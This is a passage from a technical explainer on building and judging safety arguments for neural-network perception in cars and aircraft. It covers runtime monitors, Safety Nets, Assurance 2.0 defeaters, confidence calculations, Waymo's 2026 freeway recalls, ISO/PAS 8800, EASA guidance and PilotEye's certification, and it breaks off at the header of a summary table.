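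*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) predicts when a detector has missed a person by comparing the detector's internal features with those of a foundation model, a large network trained on very broad data. The foundation model was probably trained on many images of snowy signs, so this removes one shared cause of failure. Both networks still use the same image, so a drop of mud on the lens can hide a person from both.

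Giving the monitor a different kind of sensor from the detector's avoids failures caused by sharing one sensor type, but may introduce others. Radar, for instance, works in the dark but can't read a sign. If all the sensors share a power supply or a computer, one hardware fault can disable both the detector and its monitor. A team should therefore list everything the detector and the monitor share, including training data, labels, sensors and hardware, and test the monitor on failures that each shared item could cause.

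### Safety Nets

Systems whose engineers can list every failure in advance avoid nearly all of these difficulties. ACAS X, the family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu, chooses its advice from large tables. Even a heavily reduced table for horizontal manoeuvres takes more than 2 GB, while a current flight computer has about 512 MB of memory. A neural network can compress the table, but it makes mistakes.

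A Safety Net stores the mistakes separately. At the German Aerospace Center, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built one for each of two simplified, open-source versions of the system:

1. They trained small networks on the entire table. They held nothing back for testing, because the networks only had to reproduce a known list.
2. They ran the networks on every entry and compared the advice with the table.
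3. They stored every entry that a network got wrong, with the correct advice, in a lookup table of exceptions.
4. In operation, the system rounds the situation to the nearest entry and checks the exceptions first. It uses the network only if the entry is not there.

| | Horizontal advice | Vertical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
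| Exceptions | about 7,500 | about 814,000 |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

On these entries the exceptions table catches every error and raises no false alarms. A less accurate network would need a larger exceptions table, but the combined advice would stay the same. The system returns advice in less than a tenth of a millisecond, and ACAS X requires only one update per second.

Christensen and colleagues' guarantee covers every value of the time to closest approach in the table, and vertical advice as well, but only at points on a grid. An earlier Safety Net for ACAS Xu divided the space of situations into 304,000 three-dimensional boxes and used formal verification to try to prove that the network's advice agreed with the table everywhere in each box. It added boxes without a proof to the exceptions. The proofs covered only one pair of aircraft speeds and one time to closest approach.

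Between grid points, the Safety Net gives the advice for the nearest grid point. The grid has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft, about 9 degrees apart if evenly spaced, so rounding can change the direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 10,000 feet, that is a sideways error of almost 800 feet in the other aircraft's position. The original system interpolates between neighbouring entries, so it may give different advice between grid points. The Safety Net's behaviour is therefore known everywhere, but the proof that it is correct applies only at the grid points.

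"Correct" means only that the advice agrees with the table, so the Safety Net would reproduce any bad advice in it. The simplified horizontal system fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, while the real standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a comparable grid for the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points in each part of the system, compared with 53,792 in theirs. They warn against treating their memory figures as estimates for a certified product.

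The method can't work for camera images, because it needs a list of all possible inputs with the right answer for each. There are about 10^7398 possible colour images of even 32 by 32 pixels, and no table gives the correct label for all of them. Storing only the images on which the detector has failed would not help either, because no image recurs exactly. The system could look for similar images instead, but it would then be an activation monitor, which misses some failures and raises false alarms.

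Stop signs themselves can be counted, however, so a fleet could record the location of every sign its detector has missed and have the map override the detector there. This would correct the failure for every car that passes the sign later, but not for the first car to reach a new sign.

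## Judging whether the whole argument holds

A reviewer of the stop-sign argument receives a test report, robustness results, an analysis of the network's internal concepts and a record of monitor tests. Each of these can be sound while the conclusion is still wrong, so the reviewer also has to examine how they fit together:

1. Read the top claim and its assumptions. "On city streets in daylight, the car fails to stop for at most 1 stop sign in 500" may assume working brakes, a clean lens and a speed below 50 km/h. Someone has to be responsible for making sure that each assumption holds.
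2. Test each step from sub-claims to claim by asking whether the sub-claims could all be true and the claim false.
3. Look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, an item of evidence or a step between them.
4. Check that every item of evidence concerns the version being released, with the same weights, software and camera. Hawkins's haze curve, for instance, may belong to a speed-limit classifier.

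### A step rewritten as formal logic

The second check is harder than it sounds, because people fill gaps in an argument without noticing. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, studied a pedestrian detector that sometimes draws its boxes too small. Their remedy enlarges every box by the largest factors that any training image required, in their example 1.9 times in width and 1.2 times in height. They gave two reasons to believe that the enlarged boxes always cover the pedestrian in operation:

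- The training images faithfully represent the ODD.
- In the training images, the enlarged box always covers the label.

They then translated the argument into formulas for a theorem prover, a program that checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The conclusion did not follow, even though they had given the first premise the extremely strong meaning that whatever holds for the training images holds throughout the ODD. The argument lacked the premise that the labels contain the pedestrians. If a labeller draws a box around only a person's upper body, the enlarged box can cover the label and leave the legs outside. The proof succeeded once they added this premise and the rule that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C.

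A proof of this kind does not show that its premises are true, and no team could establish the first one in such a strong form. The conclusion is also too weak to show that the car is safe to drive, because a detector that drew a box around the whole of every image would satisfy it. But a few lines of logic were enough to find the missing claim, which a test score could not have revealed.

### Assurance 2.0 and its defeaters

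Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby wrote the manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020) after seeing conventional safety cases struggle with autonomous systems driven by machine learning. It keeps the tree of claims, arguments and evidence, but calls for stricter reasoning and a systematic search for defeaters. Each step can also have a side claim stating when the step is valid. For example, the step from "few misses in the test" to "few misses on the road" needs the side claim that the approaches in the test are representative of those on the road.

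*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of defeater by what they attack:

| Kind | What it attacks | Example for the stop-sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | A claim | Last week a car drove through a stop sign in clear weather |
| Undermining | An item of evidence | The labellers overlooked signs in hedges |
| Undercutting | A step | A low miss rate per frame does not ensure a low miss rate per approach |

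A defeater can start as a vague doubt, such as "something is missing here". Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, attach it to the suspect part of the argument. Until someone has investigated the doubt, that part and every claim above it, including the top one, count as unsupported. The investigation is itself a small argument, which other defeaters can attack. If it confirms the doubt, the team has to change the argument or the system, or accept the problem as a residual risk small enough to tolerate. If it refutes the doubt, the record stays in the case for the next reviewer who shares it. The method is meant to counter confirmation bias, since people who have spent years on a detector tend to look for reasons to release it.

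Suppose a reviewer suspects that some verification images show the same junctions as the training images. The team traces all 2,000 test approaches, none of which had a miss, and discards the 300 at shared junctions. Supporting a limit of 1 miss in 500 takes 1,497 approaches without a miss, so the remaining 1,700 are enough. If the team had to discard 600, the remaining 1,400 would be too few to support the claim.

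An argument may have no open defeaters only because nobody looked hard for them. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) warn in *Defeater Cards* that poor records let a team game an audit and project false confidence. They propose a standard card for each defeater, based on 16 criteria. The card records who raised the defeater and against which version, why the team dismissed it (if it did), what risk remains and what should prompt the team to reconsider it. So far they have tried the cards only in two case studies of their own.

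Language models can suggest defeaters in bulk. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) examines 171 of them, written for an adaptive cruise control system and for the machine protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. One is that nobody has analysed the internal functioning of the cruise control's machine-learning system, so its failures may be unpredictable. This worry is fair but applies to almost every neural network, and a team can do little with it until someone names a particular failure to look for.

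Assurance 2.0 also doesn't specify which claims a team needs. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) try to identify them for end-to-end driving. They divide the work into requirements, testing and the period after release, and ask about six factors in each, such as people, methods and measurement. This makes a useful checklist, but like most checklists, it can have all the right headings and still leave gaps under them.

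### How the four claims can fail together

The four kinds of evidence for trusting the detector are often less independent than they appear, because the same team produces all of them from the same images, labels and list of conditions.

| Shared flaw | Test data (G5) | Robustness (G7) | Internal representation (G6) | Failure detection (G3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The data contain no snow-covered signs | The score includes no misses in snow | No test starts from a snow-covered sign | Nobody sees whether the octagon concept survives snow | Nobody tests the monitor on these misses |
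| The list of conditions omits roadworks | Coverage still reaches 100% | Nobody tries dust or temporary lighting | Nobody looks for reliance on permanent poles | The ODD check has no limit for roadworks |
| The labels omit signs in hedges | Misses go uncounted | Nobody checks these signs | Predictors learn that these are not octagons | A correct alarm counts as a false one |

The last cell is a particular problem because the team might adjust the monitor so that it stops raising correct alarms. Burton and colleagues likewise note that test data probably have many of the same biases as the training data.

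A second line of evidence can add much less confidence if it shares a cause of error with the first. Suppose two lines of evidence support the same claim, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If they are independent, the chance that both mislead is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If a single cause, such as bad labels, accounts for every case in which either misleads, the chance that both mislead is still 10%, so the second line adds nothing. If half of each 10% comes from a shared cause, the chance is about 5%.

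Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula that translates such doubt into risk:

overall risk = (chance the argument is right × risk if it is right) + (chance it is wrong × risk if it is wrong)

Suppose the detector misses 1 sign in 10,000 if the argument is right and 1 in 50 if it is wrong. If the argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, the overall miss rate is about 1 in 3,300. If that chance is 10%, the miss rate is 1 in 478, which fails the target of 1 in 500. The release decision can therefore depend on whether the two lines of evidence share a cause, even if the evidence itself stays the same.

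A team can reduce the overlap by having different people label the monitor's test images, taking the robustness images from another city, or checking the detector against a map that nobody used in training. It can also use one line of evidence to question another. Burton and colleagues masked the lower half of pedestrians in street images and found that some internal features became much less active. One went from being active in 85% of images to 5%. They concluded that the test data needed another look, because a simple count of missed people would not reveal that the network depended on legs. The experiment is weak evidence of that dependence, since a blank patch would make many features less active, but it gave the team a specific doubt to investigate.

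### Putting numbers on confidence

Any calculation of overall confidence first needs a rule for combining sub-claims. Bloomfield and Rushby apply several rules to the same three sub-claims, in which a reviewer has 90%, 85% and 80% confidence:

| How the sub-claims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, dependence unknown | Add the doubts | at least 55% |
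| All must be true, independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before | Multiply 0.90, 0.89 and 0.95, where the last two assume that the earlier sub-claims hold | 76% |
| Each covers a separate, equal share of the concerns | Take the average | 85% |
| All address the same concerns and overlap completely | Take the highest | 90% |
| All address the same concerns independently | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

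The remaining doubt ranges from 0.3% to 45% depending on the rule, so the choice of rule matters more than small changes in the inputs. The four claims about the detector don't fit any single row. Testing and robustness address partly different concerns, but the sub-claims about the alarm form a chain, because an alarm is useful only if it comes early enough and the car then stops. Confidence falls quickly along a chain. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to a claim that an operator would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. They put confidence in detecting an attack, revising the safety case and removing the system at 48%, 81% and 56%, which multiply to 22%. They also note that the method leaves practitioners to decide how much confidence is enough.

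Dempster-Shafer theory lets a reviewer leave some belief uncommitted, for example by assigning 0.9 to "the claim is true" and 0.1 to "don't know". Combining two such opinions by the theory's standard rule leaves 0.01 for "don't know", which is the same 1% as in the earlier example and depends on the same assumption of independence. Cheng and colleagues add that the result is only an upper bound. In their pedestrian example, full confidence in both premises would produce full confidence in a conclusion that did not follow from them.

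Subjective logic, the method behind CUBICS, divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r successes and s failures, the usual formulas are

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) apply subjective logic to a detector of construction cones that found 2,334 cones and missed 106. From these counts they calculate a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. The uncertainty is so low because the formula counts every cone as an independent trial and does not account for the quality of the data. They therefore add more uncertainty by hand, so the result still depends on judgment.

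Bayesian networks can represent shared causes directly, since each claim has a table of probabilities that depend on other claims. Bloomfield and Rushby built one for software testing in which the test oracle (whatever decides if an answer is right) may be wrong. For the stop-sign detector, the labels are the oracle. Bloomfield and Rushby report that an incorrect system would pass the tests 33.07% of the time, but the probabilities in their tables give about 14%. They say they "plucked" the inputs "from the air", so the mistake has no consequences there, but in a real safety case a reviewer could not tell from the two decimal places that the figure was wrong.

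These methods also take work to apply. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) compares three of them on an argument of about 350 claims and items of evidence, a typical size for published cases. Certus, which Diemert and Weber designed, uses verbal levels of belief such as "high" and rules for combining them.

| Method | Decisions, worst case | Hours, average case |
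|---|---|---|
| Certus | 10,141 | 13 |
| Bayesian network | 971 | 14 |
| Dempster-Shafer | 1,716 | 26 |

The hours are estimates from a model, and nobody timed any reviewers. The model assumes that each judgment about an item of evidence takes five minutes, and the Dempster-Shafer method needs two judgments per item where the others need one. If the second judgment took only a few seconds, the method's total would fall to about 15 hours. The comparison gives little reason to choose one method over another, but it suggests that the calculations are practical, since two or three days of work is little compared with the effort of collecting 30,000 test encounters.

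The more serious objection is that the numbers give a false impression of precision. Graydon and Holloway's *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), a NASA study, reviewed 12 techniques and found little evidence that any would give trustworthy results in practice. In one counterexample, a method put confidence in a system's safety at about 90% when confidence in the list of hazards was 99.9%, and still at 86% when confidence in the list was 0.01%. In another, averaging the confidence in two sub-claims, 95% and 50%, gives 72.5%. Replacing the first with ten smaller sub-claims, each also at 95%, raises the average to 90.9% without any new evidence.

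Bloomfield and Rushby reply that a reviewer should check the logic and resolve the defeaters before calculating anything, which would rule out an argument with a hopeless sub-claim. This handles the extreme cases but helps less when a reviewer accepts a sub-claim at 80% because nobody has thought of the snow. They acknowledge the danger and cite the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather. Words can mislead too, and they note that officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion understood "fair chance" differently.

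Confidence numbers are most useful for comparisons. If halving the doubt about the labels raises overall confidence more than doubling the number of test drives would, the team knows where to spend its money. The comparison can hold even when the inputs are rough. A list of the remaining defeaters deserves much more trust than a statement that the argument is "99.7% certain".

### What a change invalidates

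An argument describes one version of a system in one environment, and both change after release.

| Change | What usually still holds | What needs new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Hazards, requirements, correct labels | Test results, robustness proofs, concept predictors, monitor thresholds |
| New camera | Proofs about the network on the old images | Whether the test images resemble the new ones; position estimates; monitor thresholds |
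| New city | Results for conditions that look the same there | How often each condition occurs; unfamiliar sign designs; reliance on local cues; the map |

Retraining invalidates the most evidence because it changes the weights, and every measurement was made on the old ones. If each new version fixes failures found in the last test, the verification images also gradually become tuning data. A seemingly smaller change, such as a new camera, may also invalidate evidence. Burton and colleagues warn that a network can come to depend on hidden features of the lenses and image filters used in training.

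*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving version numbers to a component's stated assumptions and expected outputs, and updating them as the model, the training data, the operating domain and the evidence from operation change. A reviewer could then see at once if a proof applied to version 3 of the weights while the car was running version 5.

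### Which field signals should reopen the argument

Continuous assurance cases, also called dynamic safety cases, link their claims to measurements from operation. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, calls these measurements safety performance indicators. Each indicator has a threshold tied to a particular claim, and crossing it counts as evidence against that claim. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues distinguish leading indicators, such as a rise in low-confidence detections, from lagging ones, such as crashes. Some indicators need checking only after an event, such as a software release.

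Suppose the team has argued that the network misses 1 stop sign in 10,000. The example fleet passes 20,000 stop signs a day, so it should miss about 14 a week. If the team reopens the argument whenever it counts 25 or more misses in a week, chance alone will trigger a review about once in four years, assuming misses are independent. If the miss rate doubles, there is about a three in four chance of a review in the first week. Misses that come in clusters will cause more needless reviews, and the threshold has to be lower if the team can find only some of the misses in the logs. Some events should reopen the argument whatever the count, such as a miss caused by a condition not on the team's list.

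Herd, Heinemann and colleagues propose updating the opinion about a claim after every ten frames. A frame is a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Frames without violations raise belief slowly, while a violation immediately moves some belief to disbelief. If the penalty is proportional to the share of violations, one violation in ten frames would cut belief from about 0.96 to 0.88, whereas adding that frame to the 2,440 earlier results would hardly change it. This makes sense for a warning signal, but the 0.88 is no longer an estimate of how often the detector works. They also demonstrated the rule in a simulator, where the position of every cone is known. Counting missed cones on the road would require a map, a second sensor or people to review the recordings.

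### Waymo and freeway construction zones

The driverless taxi company Waymo had to reconsider its safety case for freeway driving several times in 2026. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in April in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it introduced operational fixes. On May 18, seven cars drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company restricted freeway driving again the next day, before it identified the root causes. In June it decided to recall 3,871 driving systems. It began updating the software on June 16 and returning to freeways on June 25.

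Waymo describes the defect as giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first is a fault in the car's decisions and the second a fault in its perception, and the wording leaves unclear how much each contributed. The report does not attribute the events to a neural network. The remedy addressed both possible faults and also made cars slow down when they detect they may be in a construction zone.

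Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that on November 5 three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, and the company suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. Waymo said the construction-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department stressed that the November events came after corrective actions for similar ones in May. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) adds that the cars kept operating on city streets.

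In Assurance 2.0 terms, the November construction-zone event is a rebutting defeater for the claim that the June remedy was sufficient. Waymo responded by narrowing the ODD, which a company can do within a day because it doesn't have to know the cause first. Waymo did the same in another 2026 recall. According to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the company tightened weather limits and updated its maps while still developing the full remedy.

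Widening the ODD again takes much more evidence. The seven cars on May 18 may represent only one or two independent failures, since every car in a fleet can make the same mistake at the same closure. Successes at the same closure aren't independent either, so a thousand cars correctly avoiding one closure provide far less evidence than cars avoiding a thousand different closures. The DMV wants proof of "effective corrective actions" but has not publicly given a number. To show with 95% confidence that the cars wrongly enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 closures, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent closures with no wrongful entries, all with the software it intends to release.

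## What certification demands and what the evidence can supply

The California DMV asks for proof without publishing a number, and other regulators and standards bodies do much the same. They have described the kinds of evidence they expect for a neural network in a car or an aircraft, but they mostly leave developers to argue how much is enough.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks of a car maker

For cars, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2024. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 is voluntary unless a contract or a law refers to it. It covers AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, whether the AI performs a function itself, such as finding signs, or serves as a safety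 mechanism for something else. It therefore applies to a learned monitor as well as to the detector.

An assessor who opens it to look up the permitted miss rate for a stop-sign detector won't find one. ISO explains in the introduction that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements that would bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level. It offers principles for building a "project-specific assurance argument" instead. These are the main subjects that a team has to work through:

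| Subject | What it includes | A question it raises for the stop-sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | Context, categories of evidence, the role of numerical targets, evaluation of the finished argument | Why is one missed sign in 500 acceptable, and who checked the reasoning? |
| Safety requirements | Definition of the input space, limits on output errors, metrics and thresholds | How many missed frames add up to a missed sign? |
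| Data | Safety analysis of the dataset, then its requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance | What could happen on the road if the images contain no snow? |
| Verification and validation | Component tests, integration, virtual and physical testing, validation of the whole system | Does the car stop, or does the detector only report the sign? |
| Operation | Field data, periodic re-evaluation of the argument, re-validation and re-approval after retraining | Which test results still count once the weights have changed? |

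The part on data improves on older standards because it gives a dataset a life cycle much like that of a physical component. In ordinary engineering usage, verifying a dataset means checking it against its written requirements, and validating it means checking that those requirements suit the job. A set of images that covers all 1,728 combinations in Hawkins's table would pass verification. It should fail validation for a car that will drive in snow, but only if someone notices that the table omits snow.

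The document leaves much to the team's judgment. ISO notes that it focuses on machine learning in general and does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. Two manufacturers could follow it conscientiously and set permitted miss rates that differ by a factor of ten, as long as each could justify its own.

### How it fits with the other road-vehicle rules

ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis. The team does that work for the whole vehicle under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and passes the resulting safety requirements down to the AI. *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, a conference talk by Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025), reduced each document to a question or two. For ISO 26262, the question is whether engineers implemented the specified function correctly. For ISO 21448, the questions are whether the specified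 function is safe enough and whether the system copes with the insufficiencies of its parts. For ISO/PAS 8800, the question is whether people can trust the AI's decisions.

ISO/PAS 8800 overlaps with two other standards, because it adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 for the system's functional insufficiencies. ISO 21448 is meant for functions that depend on awareness of the surroundings, but ISO/PAS 8800 also covers others, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its own performance. Some AI is simple enough for ISO 26262 alone.

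ISO's catalogue already lists the 2024 edition as due for revision. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is a separate project that follows on from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a guide to AI in safety functions in any industry. Several ideas in ISO/PAS 8800 also come from TR 5469.

Car makers also seem to be at an early stage in using ISO/PAS 8800. For their master's thesis, *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) held twelve interviews with practitioners and researchers, then six more to evaluate their proposals. Some individuals knew the document, but their organisations largely had no formal process for conforming to it. Interviewees also said that standards don't match real projects, which makes verification more burdensome and leads to shortcuts. Twelve interviews are too few to establish how common these problems are. They are plausible, though, because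 teams that release software continuously often leave conformance until the end, when fixing a gap in the training data takes much more work than fixing a line of code.

A voluntary specification matters more when a law requires the argument it describes. WP.29, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules, has developed a regulation on automated driving systems that requires manufacturers to produce a safety case. They must also show that their organisation manages safety properly and monitors its vehicles in service. The safety case covers the whole driving system, so the stop-sign detector would be one branch of it, and ISO/PAS 8800 is an obvious guide to writing that branch.

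### EASA's objectives for machine learning

Aviation has no equivalent published standard yet, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has set out what it wants in a 283-page concept paper (Issue 02, March 2024). The paper covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with them (Level 2). EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives and warns that it is neither definitive nor detailed guidance.

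Conventional aircraft development follows a V. Engineers break requirements down on the left side and test the resulting parts, then the assembled system, on the right. EASA's process adds phases for data, training and checking the trained model, which turns the V into a W. Its objectives bear on all four claims:

- Data: the developer shows that the data are correct, complete and representative.
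- Generalisation: the developer gives a quantified bound on how much worse the network may perform on new inputs.
- Stability and robustness: the network behaves acceptably across the entire operational design domain (ODD), including rare and extreme cases.
- Explainability: engineers, authorities and users get the information they need to understand what the system does and where its limits lie.
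- Safety risk mitigation: the developer deals with the risk that remains because nobody can fully see inside the network.

The explainability objective has two audiences. During development and after an incident, engineers and investigators need to know why the network gave a given output. In flight, a pilot needs much briefer information, such as whether the system can currently see well enough to be useful. A concept score for a wing or a propeller might help an engineer but would only distract a pilot.

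EASA adjusts the objectives to the risk, so an application that only suggests radio frequencies needs less evidence than one that guides a landing. EASA (2026) applied the same principle to tools in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. A tool needs qualification, the formal process of showing that engineers can rely on it, if people use its output in safety work without fully and independently checking it. With such a check, the tool may not need qualification. A team that let one network label the verification images for another would therefore have to check the labels or qualify the labelling network.

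The concept paper is guidance, but EASA can make it binding for a particular aircraft project through a special condition, an extra requirement for a feature that existing rules don't cover. *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (EASA, 2022) is a special condition for machine learning. It requires applicants to show compliance with every applicable objective in the first issue of the concept paper. EASA wrote the condition after receiving proposals to put a trained neural network in an aircraft. It reasoned that the existing specifications for small aeroplanes did not adequately cover explainability or ethics.

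### Proposed rules and a draft standard

Several documents are meant to replace or supplement this arrangement, but none was final when its publisher or the aviation press last reported on it.

| Document | Purpose | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation (Level 3) | Published June 3, 2026; comments closed August 12 |
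| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposes general specifications for trustworthy AI | Published November 10, 2025; comments closed in March 2026; responses still due in September |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Gives industry a standard process for developing machine learning | Draft in late October 2026; target date December 31 |

Proposed Issue 03 extends EASA's guidance to operations where the human user is remote or absent. EASA (2026) calls it the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. It matters for aircraft such as pilotless air taxis because no pilot is there to notice what the network misses.

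NPA stands for Notice of Proposed Amendment, EASA's usual first step towards changing its rules. The 2025 notice proposes "detailed specifications", a form of soft law, for AI that assists people or cooperates with them. AVweb reported from EASA's AI conference in September 2026 that a second proposal will apply this general framework to individual areas of aviation. An applicant may have to wait for both to know exactly what the rules will require of a particular cockpit system.

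The EU AI Act is one reason for this work. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and reaches aircraft indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. It reaches road vehicles in a similar way, by amending the EU's vehicle approval rules. EASA presents the notice as a response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems on risk management, data governance, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These requirements give the claims about data, robustness and monitoring more legal weight, but the Act calls for an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and doesn't specify a failure rate for any of the claims.

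Industry is writing its own standard through SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, which will publish the same text under two numbers. Their joint committee, formed in 2019, reported in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that a first ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments and that it hoped to publish in June 2026. By late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gave a target of December 31, with companion reports containing supporting information and worked examples due six months later. Early users would have the standard's objectives without the reports that show how to meet them.

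The first issue of the standard will be deliberately limited to networks that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze, and will apply only up to design assurance level C. Teams can't use it for components that the hazard assessment assigns to level A or B.

Level C corresponds to failures that regulators class as major, such as those that significantly increase the crew's workload. For large aeroplanes, regulators expect such failures at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. Testing would need about 300,000 hours without a failure to show this with 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 light aircraft, each flying 200 hours a year, would take 15 years to accumulate those hours. Showing that catastrophic failures are rare enough would take 10,000 times as many hours, so the limit keeps the first networks closer to what testing can show.

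Aviation certification has never required such a test of ordinary software. DO-178C assigns no failure rate to a software level, and a program meets level C when its developers complete the prescribed reviews, tracing and tests. The draft standard's committee, by contrast, describes machine-learning safety in terms of performance at set thresholds and accepted error. It also holds that a deployed model is software, and so is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified.

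These two statements are consistent only if "correct" means "meets the threshold", since even an excellent detector sometimes misses. The threshold comes from the system's requirements, not from the standard. The standard can make a team follow a disciplined process for meeting a miss rate of 1 in 500, but the team first has to justify that figure elsewhere.

### PilotEye's five years in certification

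PilotEye, a camera system for small aeroplanes, has been going through this process since before most of these documents existed. It uses neural networks to spot other traffic, including gliders, drones and birds that send out no electronic signal, and warns the pilot, who decides what to do. The Swiss company Daedalean, founded in 2016, developed it with Avidyne, an American avionics manufacturer.

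According to Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes*, Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, the approval needed to add equipment to an existing type of aircraft. EASA was to validate the result at the same time. The system's target is level C.

Daedalean had also helped to shape the guidance. The company says on its website that EASA used its 2020 concept of learning assurance in the first guidance for machine learning. EASA and Daedalean also studied visual traffic detection together, and their report covers runtime monitoring, the detection of unfamiliar inputs and explainability. Collaborating was sensible because a regulator can't write workable rules for a technology it has never examined. But it also means that the objectives probably suit this kind of product better than most, so PilotEye's progress may be a poor guide to how the next applicant will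 fare.

The expected approval date has slipped repeatedly. Daedalean's roadmap once put level C approval in 2023, followed in 2024 by an upgrade to level B for automatic emergency landings. In 2025 the company told the aviation magazine AIN that it expected certification by the end of that year (*Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight*). CAPA's news brief *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* gives a later estimate from Guillaume Soudain, head of EASA's AI programme, who expected that a traffic detection system, probably this one, might gain approval early in 2026.

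There is no public report that either regulator has approved it. The most recent detailed account, AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye* from October 2025, says that the product had passed two of four audits, with the third due to begin that summer, and that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified in civil aviation. In January 2026 Destinus (2026), which makes unmanned aircraft for civil and military customers, completed its purchase of Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs and promised to continue the civil work.

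In the FAA's usual sequence, the first audit examines the plans, the second the development, the third the verification, and the fourth the final evidence of compliance. PilotEye had passed the first two, so two regulators had accepted its plan and the way it was being carried out. The difficulties with representative data and failure rates would appear in the third audit, which examines test results.

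The public evidence describes Daedalean's method. Its chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, told Scerri (2025, *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*) that the company divides the world into regions and flies in Europe and the United States to collect data. It trains the network on one dataset, verifies it on a separate one and then locks it. Gouverneur gives no miss rate, false alarm rate or number of test encounters in the interviews, so an outsider can't tell how strong the safety case is.

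Gouverneur also stresses that the locked network is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same output. EUROCAE, in describing its working group, calls AI systems "fundamentally non-deterministic", which is wrong for a locked network on suitable hardware. Determinism helps investigators because they can replay a failure, but it does little to show that the network is safe. The Daedalean network that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter would presumably have made the same mistake every time it was given the same image.

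The safety case for PilotEye is easier to make than one for a stop-sign detector in a driverless car, because the pilot and any electronic traffic warnings remain in place. Suppose a pilot alone overlooks 20% of gliders on a collision course and the cameras miss 10%. If the misses are independent, both fail in 2% of encounters. If the pilot comes to rely on the system, looks outside less and so misses 60%, both fail in 6%. That is still better than an unaided pilot, but three times the 2% calculated first. Haze also makes independence doubtful, because it hides gliders from both the cameras and the pilot. EASA warns in its paper for the Asia-Pacific conference that users may over-trust AI. The size of this effect would have to be measured in trials with pilots, because no test of the network can measure it.

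### The gaps, claim by claim

The table sets these demands beside the evidence for each of the four claims.

| Claim | What the rules and guidance ask | What the evidence can supply | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
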